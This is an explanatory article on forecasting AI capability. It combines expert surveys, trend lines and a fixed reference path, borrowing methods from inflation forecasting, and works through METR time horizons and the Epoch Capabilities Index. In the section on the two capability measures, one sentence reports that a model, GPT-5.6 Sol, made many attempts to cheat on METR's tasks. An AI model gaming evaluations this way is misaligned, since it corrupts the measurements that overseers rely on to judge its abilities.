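# Combining expert surveys with a fixed reference path to forecast AI progress

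## Surveys, trends and reference paths

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how capable AI systems will be on a future date, or when they will reach a stated level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organisation RAND, covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on the growth of computing power, and the continuation of past trends. Economists who forecast inflation also use surveys and trends, but they have a target as well, commonly 2% a year, which the central bank announces in advance. They combine the target with the survey and the past data in a statistical model. Using that model for AI is a proposal. AI forecasters do not appear to have published such an application, and it is an open question whether it would do better than extending the past trend in a straight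 line.

### Three sources of a forecast

Suppose a family wants to know when it can move into its new house. It can ask five tradespeople for a date and take the middle answer. It can check how long each finished stage took and assume the rest will go at the same pace. Or it can look at the schedule in the contract, which the builder signed before work began and which stays the same even if work is delayed.

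A survey forecast is a summary, usually the median, of what a panel of experts or forecasters expects for a stated quantity or date. Trend extrapolation is forecasting by continuing a line fitted to past data. A reference path, or anchor, is a series of future values, such as a contract schedule, that someone states in advance and holds fixed while new data arrive.

Surveys, trends and reference paths each contain information that the others lack. On a building project, a survey of the tradespeople may reveal that the roof tiles are stuck in a port, which will not affect the pace of work for another month. The trend comes from the record of finished stages, which is free of hopes and rumours and which anyone can check. The reference path is the schedule, which reflects what the parties thought feasible before the latest good or bad week, so the forecast can return to it when recent data are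 abnormal. If the builder pays a penalty for lateness, he also has a reason to meet the schedule. Central banks have a similar reason to hit an inflation target, but no institution is responsible for keeping AI capability on a published path.

The roof tiles have a close counterpart in AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, so a trend line through public models would miss part of it that an Anthropic researcher on a survey panel would know about. How much of this reaches a survey depends on who sits on the panel and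 what they may disclose. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Why averaging can help

Suppose the panel's median forecast is 8, the trend line gives 13, and the true value turns out to be 10. The two forecasts are off by 2 and 3, but their average, 10.5, is off by only 0.5 because one was too low and the other too high. If the panel's median were 12 instead, the average would be 12.5, which is more accurate than the trend but less accurate than the panel. The average's error is never larger than the mean of the two forecasts' errors, but it is smaller than both only when the forecasts miss in opposite directions by similar enough amounts.

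Nobody knows beforehand on which side the errors will fall, so the general case needs variances. Write $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the standard deviations of the two errors (their typical sizes) and $\rho$ for the correlation between them, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they move in lockstep. If neither source leans persistently to one side, the error of the simple average has the variance

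$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2\right).$$

If two sources each have a typical error of 4 and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has a typical error of 2.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 3.8, so combining the sources is hardly worth the effort.

A simple average also works badly when one source is much less accurate than the other. If their typical errors are 2 and 10, with no correlation, the average has a typical error of 5.1, so the forecaster would do better to use the better source alone. When errors are uncorrelated, this is true whenever the worse source's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the better one's. Weighting each source by its precision (one divided by the variance of its error) avoids the problem. Here it gives the better source 96% of the weight and a typical error of 1.96,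 only slightly below the 2 from using that source alone.

Shared error is the more serious worry for AI. Sarma and colleagues, who state that language models mainly drafted their report, treat the recent move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. But the methods may not be independent. Survey respondents can read the prediction markets, and both respondents and traders can look at the same capability charts that trend forecasters extend. If the charts are misleading, all three groups' forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and no weighting will cancel the error.

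### Two measures of AI capability

One of those charts, from METR, plots the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's probability of success at each task length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

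The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long people take; agents are usually several times faster on tasks that they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee may need much less time for the same work.

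The most reliable recent value on the Time Horizon 1.1 task suite is an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which METR added in May 2026 for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned at the time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite, which affects the 50% horizons of the strongest models far more than their 80% horizons. In June, METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's many attempts to cheat. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so values on the new plot may not be comparable with the old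 ones.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) takes another route. It gives each model one score, estimated jointly from results on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. A single benchmark is a poor ruler over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that model $m$ scores on benchmark $b$

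$$\text{score}(m,b)=S\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and $S$ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once, which in the 2025 paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that took both.

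The index is measured in points, which have no natural meaning or zero, so only differences between scores are informative. The published index rescales the paper's numbers, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a top score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), cites Epoch's estimate that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the four-point gap between Astra and Sol is about three and a half months of progress. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a somewhat faster rise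 of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Both measures reduce very uneven abilities to one number, and critics doubt that it applies to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes.

### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Time horizons have grown from seconds to hours in a few years, and on an ordinary chart the early models would all lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples: the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from four to eight. Growth by a constant percentage then appears as a straight line, whose slope depends only on the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If the horizon today is $H_0$ and the doubling time is $d$ months, the horizon after $t$ months is

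$$H(t)=H_0\times 2^{\,t/d}.$$

Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If horizons double every four months from there, they reach about 25 hours after a year, an eightfold increase; if they double every seven months, they reach about 10 hours, a 3.3-fold increase. Forecasters have used both doubling times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted a possible acceleration since 2024. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's plot before the November update. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* puts the recent pace even faster, at about tenfold a year, but its author expects slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027.

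The choice also shows how a trend differs from a reference path, even though both can be straight lines on the same chart. A forecaster who wrote down the seven-month line in March 2025 and never redrew it had a reference path. One who refitted the line after every new model was extrapolating a trend, and that line became steeper as the data came in.

The ECI needs no logarithm because its points already behave like a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon ($R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Naam reports a rule of thumb of about five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. This is close to METR's four months, which supports the arithmetic but is only weak confirmation, since the rule of thumb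 comes from the models on METR's own chart.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons on 228 tasks and found the move from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

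### A value on a date, or the date of a value

A forecaster can estimate the value at a given date ("how long will the horizon be at the end of 2026?") or the date at which a given value is reached ("when will the horizon reach eight hours?"). On a steady exponential path, each answer determines the other. A twofold error in the value shifts the date by one doubling time, so the same error shifts the date further for a forecaster who expects slower growth.

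People's answers are not consistent with this arithmetic. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both kinds of question to AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The last column of the table extrapolates the growth from 1.5 hours to each group's answer for the end of 2026.

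| Group | Median 80% horizon for end of 2026 | Median year for 8-hour tasks at 80% | Year at the implied steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 2027 |

The three groups nearly agree on the value, but their dates differ by nine years. Perhaps many respondents expect growth to slow sharply after 2026. The date question also asked about tasks of "8 hours or more", which some may have read as a harder test than an eight-hour horizon. Or people may think differently about dates than about quantities. A forecaster who feeds a survey into a model has to choose which of the two answers to rely on.

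The value forecasts soon looked low. Claude Mythos Preview's result of 3 hours 6 minutes arrived before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. Trend extrapolation did no better. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, started from a 50% horizon of about five hours and a long-run trend that pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, then raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within about a month of that forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. The panel and the trend forecaster both seem to have erred on the low side, so an average of their forecasts would have been low too.

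## How inflation forecasters join a survey to an announced target

The simplest way to use a central bank's target is to predict that inflation will equal it. If the target is 2%, the forecast is 2% for each of the next two years, regardless of recent inflation. Diron and Mojon, in *Are inflation targets good inflation forecasts?* (2008), found that this rule would have beaten most statistical models. The reasons matter to anyone who wants to use a fixed path to forecast something other than inflation.

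### The target as a forecast

Diron and Mojon scored the rule in eight economies with announced targets: the euro area, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Where the central bank had announced only a range, they used the midpoint. The European Central Bank aimed for inflation below but close to 2%, so they used 1.9% for the euro area. They began scoring two years after each announcement because they assumed central banks' objectives applied over about two years. Most of the tests run from 1995 to 2007, but those for the euro area and Switzerland begin in 2001 and Norway's in 2003.

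Diron and Mojon compared the rule with five forecasts that use only past inflation. The simplest repeats last year's rate, and another takes the average of the past five years. The other three are autoregressions, which predict inflation from its own recent values. One uses levels, one uses changes, and one uses levels but lets average inflation jump after the bank changes its target. For every economy, Diron and Mojon took each forecast's mean absolute error (the average size of its misses) and subtracted the smallest one, then averaged these differences across economies. A forecast would score zero only if it had the smallest error in every economy.

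| Forecast | Average gap to the best, four quarters ahead (points) | Average gap to the best, eight quarters ahead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Last year's inflation | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Five-year average | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Autoregression in levels | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Autoregression in changes | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Autoregression with breaks | 0.18 | 0.61 |

At eight quarters, the target's gap of 0.02 points comes entirely from the United Kingdom, which has two rows in the data because the government changed the price index in 2004. The target did worse than an autoregression on the new index (0.57 against 0.48) and worse than last year's inflation on the old one (0.54 against 0.41). It was the best forecast everywhere else, but not always an accurate one. In Australia it missed by 1.11 points on average, and the other forecasts missed by more.

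Professional economists' forecasts were harder to beat. Consensus Forecasts, a monthly publication, averages their predictions for many countries. Two years ahead, the target had a smaller mean absolute error than these averages in all five economies that Diron and Mojon could compare. The gap was wide in the euro area (0.27 against 0.41) and trivial in Sweden (0.65 against 0.67). One year ahead, the economists had the smaller error in the United Kingdom (0.34 against 0.41) and Switzerland (0.21 against 0.24), although in Switzerland the target had the smaller root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses. The comparison has at most 13 yearly observations per economy, and only seven for Switzerland and the euro area, so the narrow results could easily have gone the other way.

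The target does better at longer horizons, compared with other forecasts, because the central bank needs time to influence inflation. In an earlier version of their study, Diron and Mojon found that the target performed badly one quarter ahead. An oil shock that has already happened will affect next quarter's prices whatever the bank does, and an economist who reads the news will account for it.

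They attribute the target's success to people believing it. If firms and unions expect 2% inflation, they set prices and wages accordingly, which helps to produce 2% inflation. But the American results suggest that a constant forecast can do well without an announced target if inflation stays steady near that level. The Federal Reserve had no announced target at the time, yet a constant forecast of 2% missed core US inflation, which excludes food and energy, by an average of only 0.32 percentage points eight quarters ahead. The best of the five rival forecasts missed by 0.34. Some of this accuracy is probably hindsight, since commentators arrived at the 2% figure after seeing much of the period. A constant forecast of 1.5%, the middle of the range in which observers thought the Federal Reserve was comfortable, missed by 0.49.

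### One model for past inflation, the survey and the target

Using the target as the forecast ignores both recent prices and what the economists know. Altuğ and Çakmaklı (2014), in *Inflation Targeting and Inflation Expectations*, combine all of this information in a state-space model, which uses noisy measurements to estimate unobserved quantities that change over time. The measurements here are monthly inflation, the survey forecast and the target. They applied the model to Brazil and Turkey, with data from 2001 to January 2014.

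Write $\pi_t$ for inflation in month $t$. The model splits it into a level $\alpha_t$, a seasonal effect $\gamma_t$ and a remainder that fades:

$$\pi_t-\alpha_t-\gamma_t=\varphi\,(\pi_{t-1}-\alpha_{t-1}-\gamma_{t-1})+\varepsilon_t .$$

The number $\varphi$ gives the share of last month's remainder that survives into this month, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random shock. The level changes by a slope $\mu_t$, which itself drifts:

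$$\alpha_t=\alpha_{t-1}+\mu_{t-1}+\eta_{\alpha,t},\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\eta_{\mu,t}.$$

Each $\eta$ is a random shock. If the shocks to the slope have zero variance, inflation climbs or falls at a steady average rate; if the slope is zero as well, the level simply wanders. The seasonal effects of any twelve consecutive months add up to roughly zero:

$$\gamma_t=-\sum_{j=1}^{11}\gamma_{t-j}+\eta_{\gamma,t}.$$

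Altuğ and Çakmaklı estimate the seasonal effects together with the rest of the model because official figures for emerging economies are often not seasonally adjusted, and because the seasonal swings may be related to the level of inflation, as they were in Turkey.

From these equations follows a forecast of total inflation over the next twelve months, $F_t$. With $S$ as shorthand for $\varphi+\varphi^2+\dots+\varphi^{12}$,

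$$F_t=S\,\pi_t+(12-S)\,\alpha_t+78\,\mu_t-S\,\gamma_t .$$

The slope has the coefficient 78 because it raises the level by one step in the first month, two in the second and so on up to twelve, and $1+2+\dots+12=78$. For Turkey, $\varphi$ is 0.371, so $S$ is 0.59. Suppose that the Turkish level is 0.5% a month, the slope is zero, and inflation jumps to 1.5% in a month with no seasonal effect. If the estimated level does not change, the forecast for the year rises only from 6.0% to 6.6%. A slope of −0.01 points a month, too small to see in a chart of monthly prices, would lower it by 0.78 points. Past data therefore leave the most uncertainty about the slope, where small errors change the forecast most, and a panel that knows of a coming reform can help estimate it.

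The survey enters as a noisy reading of the same forecast. If $s_t$ is the panel's twelve-month expectation,

$$s_t=F_t+\upsilon_t ,$$

where $\upsilon_t$ is random error. For Turkey, the model has a second equation of this kind for the two-month survey. The idea comes from Kozicki and Tinsley, two economists who had used surveys in this way to estimate what Americans expected inflation to be at different horizons. The error averages zero, so the equation has no room for a panel that leans persistently to one side.

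For the target $\pi^T_t$ the model does have such a term, the deviation $\delta_t$:

$$\pi^T_t=F_t+\delta_t+\upsilon^T_t,\qquad \delta_t=\delta_{t-1}+\eta_{\delta,t}.$$

The deviation follows a random walk, which means that the best guess for next month's gap is this month's gap.

Altuğ and Çakmaklı estimate the unobserved quantities with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates them as each measurement arrives and weights the measurement by its precision, the inverse of its error variance. Suppose that one month the filter forecasts 8% inflation for the year, with an error variance of 4, and the panel expects 6%, with an error variance of 1. The precisions are 0.25 and 1, so the panel's forecast gets 80% of the weight. The new forecast is 6.4%, with a variance of 0.8, and the filter lowers its estimates of the level and the slope so that they produce this forecast. How it divides the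 reduction between them depends on how uncertain each is and how strongly each affects the forecast.

The variances are unknown at the start. For any set of values, the filter also computes the probability of the observed data, and a search routine looks for the values that maximize this probability.

Central banks usually announce a target once a year, in December, while inflation and survey data arrive monthly. In a month without a target, the model multiplies the target's equation by zero, so the filter updates only on those data. The filter's uncertainty about $\delta$ grows until the next announcement. If the bank revises the target during the year, the model treats the revision as another measurement.

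### What the deviation term shows about credibility

$\delta$ is the target minus expected inflation, so a target of 5% and an expectation of 7% give a $\delta$ of −2 percentage points. $\delta$ stays near zero if people believe the bank will meet its target. A $\delta$ that is negative year after year means they expect the bank to let inflation overshoot.

Expected inflation in Turkey was above the target throughout the sample. The gap narrowed as inflation fell steeply between 2002 and 2006, then widened in the turbulence of 2006 and the financial crisis of 2008. In Brazil, apart from the crisis of 2002–03, expected inflation fluctuated around the target until 2011, when it began to rise above an unchanged target of 4.5%. Altuğ and Çakmaklı conclude that the target anchored expectations more closely in Brazil. One possible reason they mention is that Brazil's central bank kept interest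 rates high, which some economists think reduced growth considerably, while Turkey's kept them lower from 2010 on.

However, as Diron and Mojon point out, economists may trust a target in the medium run and still expect a temporary miss. A gap one year ahead therefore does not prove that they distrust the target. A small gap can also mislead, because the bank can close it by moving the target toward the forecasts. Turkey's central bank raised its target for 2009 from 4% to 7.5%, and a forecaster who looked only at $\delta$ could not tell such a change from a gain in trust.

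For forecasting, the size of the monthly shocks to $\delta$ matters as much as the level of $\delta$. If the shocks are tiny and unrelated to the model's other shocks, $\delta$ is almost constant, and the filter can estimate it fairly well after a few Decembers. Each new target then serves as one more reading of expected inflation, even if people always expect the bank to miss by the same two points. If the shocks are large, the filter attributes any surprise in the target to $\delta$ and barely changes the inflation forecast.

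The estimated variance of these shocks to $\delta$ is 0.021 for Turkey, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 2.349 for Brazil. Over a year, the shocks add up to a typical drift of about 0.5 points in Turkey and 5.3 points in Brazil. Turkey's target may therefore have been more informative than Brazil's, even though people believed it less. The comparison is rough, because the Brazilian shocks were strongly correlated with shocks to the inflation level and the crisis of 2002–03 probably enlarged them.

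### How the model forecast in Turkey and Brazil

Altuğ and Çakmaklı tested the model by forecasting inflation one to twelve months ahead from January 2007 to January 2014, using only earlier data for each forecast. They ran it with and without the surveys and compared it with several other methods, including the plain average of the past twelve months and a hybrid Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from economic activity, past inflation and the same survey expectations. The table gives root mean square errors in percentage points of monthly inflation.

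| Forecast | Turkey, 1 month | Turkey, 6 months | Turkey, 12 months | Brazil, 1 month | Brazil, 6 months | Brazil, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with surveys | 0.709 | 0.736 | 0.733 | 0.225 | 0.270 | 0.305 |
| Model without surveys | 0.723 | 0.843 | 0.982 | 0.189 | 0.332 | 0.257 |
| Twelve-month average | 0.873 | 0.899 | 0.841 | 0.219 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Autoregression | 0.999 | 1.523 | 1.154 | 0.194 | 0.598 | 0.361 |
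| Hybrid Phillips curve (lagged activity) | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.823 | 0.206 | 0.416 | 0.468 |

In Turkey, the full model beat every rival at every horizon. The surveys lowered its error by only 2% at one month but by 25% at twelve. The hybrid Phillips curve also used survey expectations but did worse, so how a forecaster uses the survey seems to matter. Altuğ and Çakmaklı credit the requirement that the survey and the model's own forecast agree apart from random error.

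In Brazil, the twelve-month average did better than the full model. Altuğ and Çakmaklı's table shows the average ahead even at one month, although they write that the model did better there. Adding the survey improved the model's forecasts at two to nine months ahead and worsened them at one month and from ten months on. Altuğ and Çakmaklı suggest that the model did worse than the average because Brazil had only one survey horizon, which gave the filter less information, and because Brazilian inflation was so smooth that a simple average was hard to improve on. They think a survey is most useful when conditions change quickly, because panellists notice the change before much of it appears in the data.

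The experiment leaves out two comparisons that a forecaster would want. The surveys account for the improvement in Turkey, but no version uses them without the target, so the tables don't show whether the target added anything. The experiment also doesn't test the unadjusted survey as a forecast on its own.

### Forecasts that decay towards an anchor

The longer the horizon, the less today's inflation should count. Suppose that inflation has a long-run anchor $\pi^*$ and that a share $\rho$ of any departure from it survives each month. The forecast for $h$ months ahead is then

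$$\pi^*+\rho^h\,(\pi_{\text{now}}-\pi^*).$$

The forecast for $h$ months ahead is a weighted average of the anchor and current inflation, and the anchor's weight, $1-\rho^h$, rises with the horizon. If the anchor is 2%, current inflation is 5% and $\rho$ is 0.9, the forecast is 2.8% for twelve months ahead and 2.2% for twenty-four.

Mehrotra and Yetman (2014), in *Decaying expectations*, fitted a more flexible version to professional forecasts for 44 economies. They set the anchor's weight at

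$$w(h)=1-e^{-(h/b)^c}.$$

The parameter $b$ is the horizon, in months, at which the anchor's weight reaches 63%. The parameter $c$ sets the shape of the curve. When $c$ is 1, the curve reproduces the constant $\rho$. When $c$ is below 1, the weight rises quickly in the first months and slowly afterwards, and when $c$ is above 1, it rises slowly at first. The panel forecasts each calendar year's inflation every month, from 24 months to one month before the year ends. Both parameters and the anchor are estimated. The estimates for 2005–12 imply the following weights.

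| Economy | Estimated anchor (standard error) | Weight at 24 months | Weight at 12 months | Weight at 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 1.84% (0.04) | 85% | 78% | 62% |
| United States | 2.28% (0.12) | 81% | 73% | 56% |
| India | 5.12% (0.25) | 83% | 57% | 18% |
| Brazil | 4.67% (0.09) | 96% | 93% | 86% |
| Turkey | 4.39% (0.36) | 61% | 16% | 1% |

Brazilian forecasters hardly moved from an anchor close to the official 4.5%. A year before the end of the year they were forecasting, Turkish forecasters still expected inflation to stay near its current rate. These results agree with the estimates of $\delta$, which came from different data and a different method. But the model fits loosely in both countries, explaining about 12% of the variation in the Brazilian forecasts and 23% in the Turkish ones, compared with 37% in the average economy. It found hardly any anchor in Venezuela,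 where its estimate was 32%, give or take twelve points.

Mehrotra and Yetman infer their anchor from the forecasts instead of taking it from an announcement, so it can move and is not a reference path. In the journal version, *Decaying Expectations* (2018), they re-estimated it over successive five-year windows, and the US anchor gradually fell to 1.9% for 2010–14. Kozicki and Tinsley's 2012 model, as Mehrotra and Yetman describe it, also lets the endpoint shift when people change their minds about the central bank's goal.

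The curve can fill gaps in a survey, which sometimes asks about this year and the distant future but not the years between. Mehrotra and Yetman cite the economists Faust and Wright, who found in 2013 that a simple exponential path from near-term to long-term survey expectations forecast inflation very well.

### Whether the combination beats the survey alone

If the panellists already know the trend and the target, adding them again in a model may not improve the forecast. *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2007) found roughly this for the United States. The paper compared surveys with time-series models, Phillips curves and models that use interest rates. For consumer prices from 1985 to 2002, the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters had an error 22% smaller than the benchmark time-series model. The best Phillips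 curve improved on the benchmark by 2%, and the best interest-rate model was 9% worse. Even a survey of ordinary consumers beat the benchmark by 10%.

Combining the forecasts rarely helped. Ang and his colleagues tried averages within and across the groups of methods for four measures of inflation, and the average beat the individual forecast with the best past record in 6 of 24 cases. For consumer prices after 1995, the average of all models was no better than the benchmark, while the professional survey alone was 14% better. Weights fitted to past performance gave the survey a weight of about 0.8 and recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the combination was still slightly less accurate than the survey alone. For core inflation, however, fitted weights did improve on the survey.

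Correcting the survey for past bias made its forecasts less accurate. In the 1985–2002 test, a simple linear correction reduced the professional survey's advantage from 22% to 4%. The biases were small compared with the ordinary forecast errors, so estimating them added more error than correcting them removed. The surveys also lost their advantage on the consumption deflator, a price index that covers a different basket and that the panel had not been asked about. On that index, the professional survey did 20% worse than the benchmark.

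The Livingston survey of economists was about 5% worse than the benchmark before 1985 and 21% better afterwards. It is the only survey that goes back far enough for this comparison. American inflation was most volatile in the earlier period, so the result fits badly with the view that surveys are most valuable when conditions change quickly.

European studies are more favourable to combining. In *Bayesian VAR forecasts, survey information and structural change in the euro area*, Ganics and Odendahl (2021) added the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several economic variables from their joint past. One of their methods was entropic tilting, which changes a forecast distribution as little as possible so that it meets a stated condition. For example, if a model generates thousands of possible futures whose average growth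 is 1.2%, but the survey panel expects 0.5%, tilting gives the low-growth futures more weight and the others less, until the average is 0.5%. The survey information significantly improved both the model's central forecasts and its probabilities. According to the working-paper version, the panel had forecast growth better than the model around the two recent recessions and in the slow recovery that followed.

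In *Combining Bayesian VARs with survey density forecasts*, Bańbura, Brenna and colleagues (2021) found that the European panel gave good central forecasts but poor probabilities. Tilting the models to the panel's average and then combining them improved both the central forecasts and the calibration.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different baselines. Ganics and Odendahl, like Altuğ and Çakmaklı, test whether adding a survey improves a model's forecasts, while Ang and his colleagues test whether adding models improves a survey's forecasts. It is quite possible that adding a survey usually helps and adding models usually doesn't. In that case, a forecaster with a good panel would use a model mainly to cover horizons that the panel did not, to update forecasts between surveys, and to measure uncertainty.

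### When the target and the survey fail together

In early 2021, American professional forecasters expected 2.2% inflation over the next year, but it turned out to be 7.3%. The Federal Reserve had already announced a 2% target, so any weighted average of the survey and the target fell between 2.0% and 2.2% and missed by more than five points. Extrapolating from the latest annual rate would not have helped, because inflation was still below 2% when the year began.

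Forecasters who trust the target will repeat it in the survey, so the agreement between the two was weaker confirmation than it looked, and they share their largest error. A model fitted to the years of stable inflation before 2021 would have made this worse, because small past errors give both sources high precision and the filter then responds slowly to the first months of high inflation.

The target's earlier success depended on conditions that its record alone doesn't show. The central bank could use the interest rate to influence inflation, and had time to do so at horizons of a year or two, whereas nobody steers AI capability in this way. The bank also had to be willing to accept the consequences of using the interest rate, as the contrast between Brazil and Turkey suggests. And the shocks had to be small enough for the bank to offset within the forecast period. Diron and Mojon's tests,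 which begin two years after each announcement and end in 2007, cover a time when inflation had already fallen and no shock like that of 2021 occurred.

The deviation term helps somewhat in such a year. As the monthly figures come in above the forecast, the filter raises the inflation level and $\delta$ turns negative, which lets the forecast move away from the target. But the correction can start only after the surprises have begun, and by then part of the forecast year is over.

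## Choosing a reference path for AI progress

AI has no announced target, so a forecaster must take a reference path from a published trend line, a scenario, a company's stated goal, or an estimate of the ability that some milestone requires. These sources differ widely. Even METR's own trend lines, fitted to different years of the same kind of data, are a factor of 26 apart after two years.

### A trend line frozen at a date

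The simplest reference path is a line that someone fitted in the past and that the forecaster then leaves alone. For time horizons, it is

$$H^*(t)=H_0\times 2^{(t-t_0)/d},$$

where $t_0$ is the date of freezing, $H_0$ the horizon on that date and $d$ the doubling time. The star marks a reference path. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs only a constant number of points a year, $g$:

$$C^*(t)=C_0+g\,(t-t_0).$$

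METR has published several values of $d$. Its fit to models from 2019 to 2025 gave about 207 days. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are close to four months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5, partly because new models had continued to follow the faster trend. The table starts every line at Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR fitted its doubling times to 50% horizons, so applying them here assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate.

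| Fitting window | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 11 hours | 36 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 21 hours | 148 hours |
| Later readings in 2026 | 4 months | 8-fold | 25 hours | 198 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 53 hours | 913 hours |

After one year, the fastest line is five times as high as the slowest. After two years, the slowest gives a horizon of less than a working week, and the fastest gives a horizon of more than five months of full-time work.

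Lines for the Epoch Capabilities Index look much closer together. Epoch's rate is 14 points a year, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, used 15 in August 2026. After two years the lines are two points apart, which is a factor of 1.3 in the time horizon by Naam's rule of thumb of five points per doubling. But both rates describe growth since 2024. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A forecaster who had fixed the line at that earlier rate in early 2024 would be 14 points too low after two years of growth at 15 points a year, or a factor of seven in the time horizon.

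The choice of fitting window determines the forecast because growth changed speed partway through the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested whether this change was real by fitting several curves, some straight and some steepening, to four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. All three measures lean towards such tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence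 of a general speed-up than agreement between three measures would normally be.

Whether the faster pace lasts depends on its cause. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power, because a company can easily multiply a small budget item by ten, but not a large one. Fixing the reference path to the 2019–2025 trend in effect assumes that the speed-up was temporary, while using the trend since 2024 assumes that it will continue. The longer window also includes more models, so one unusual release affects the trend less.

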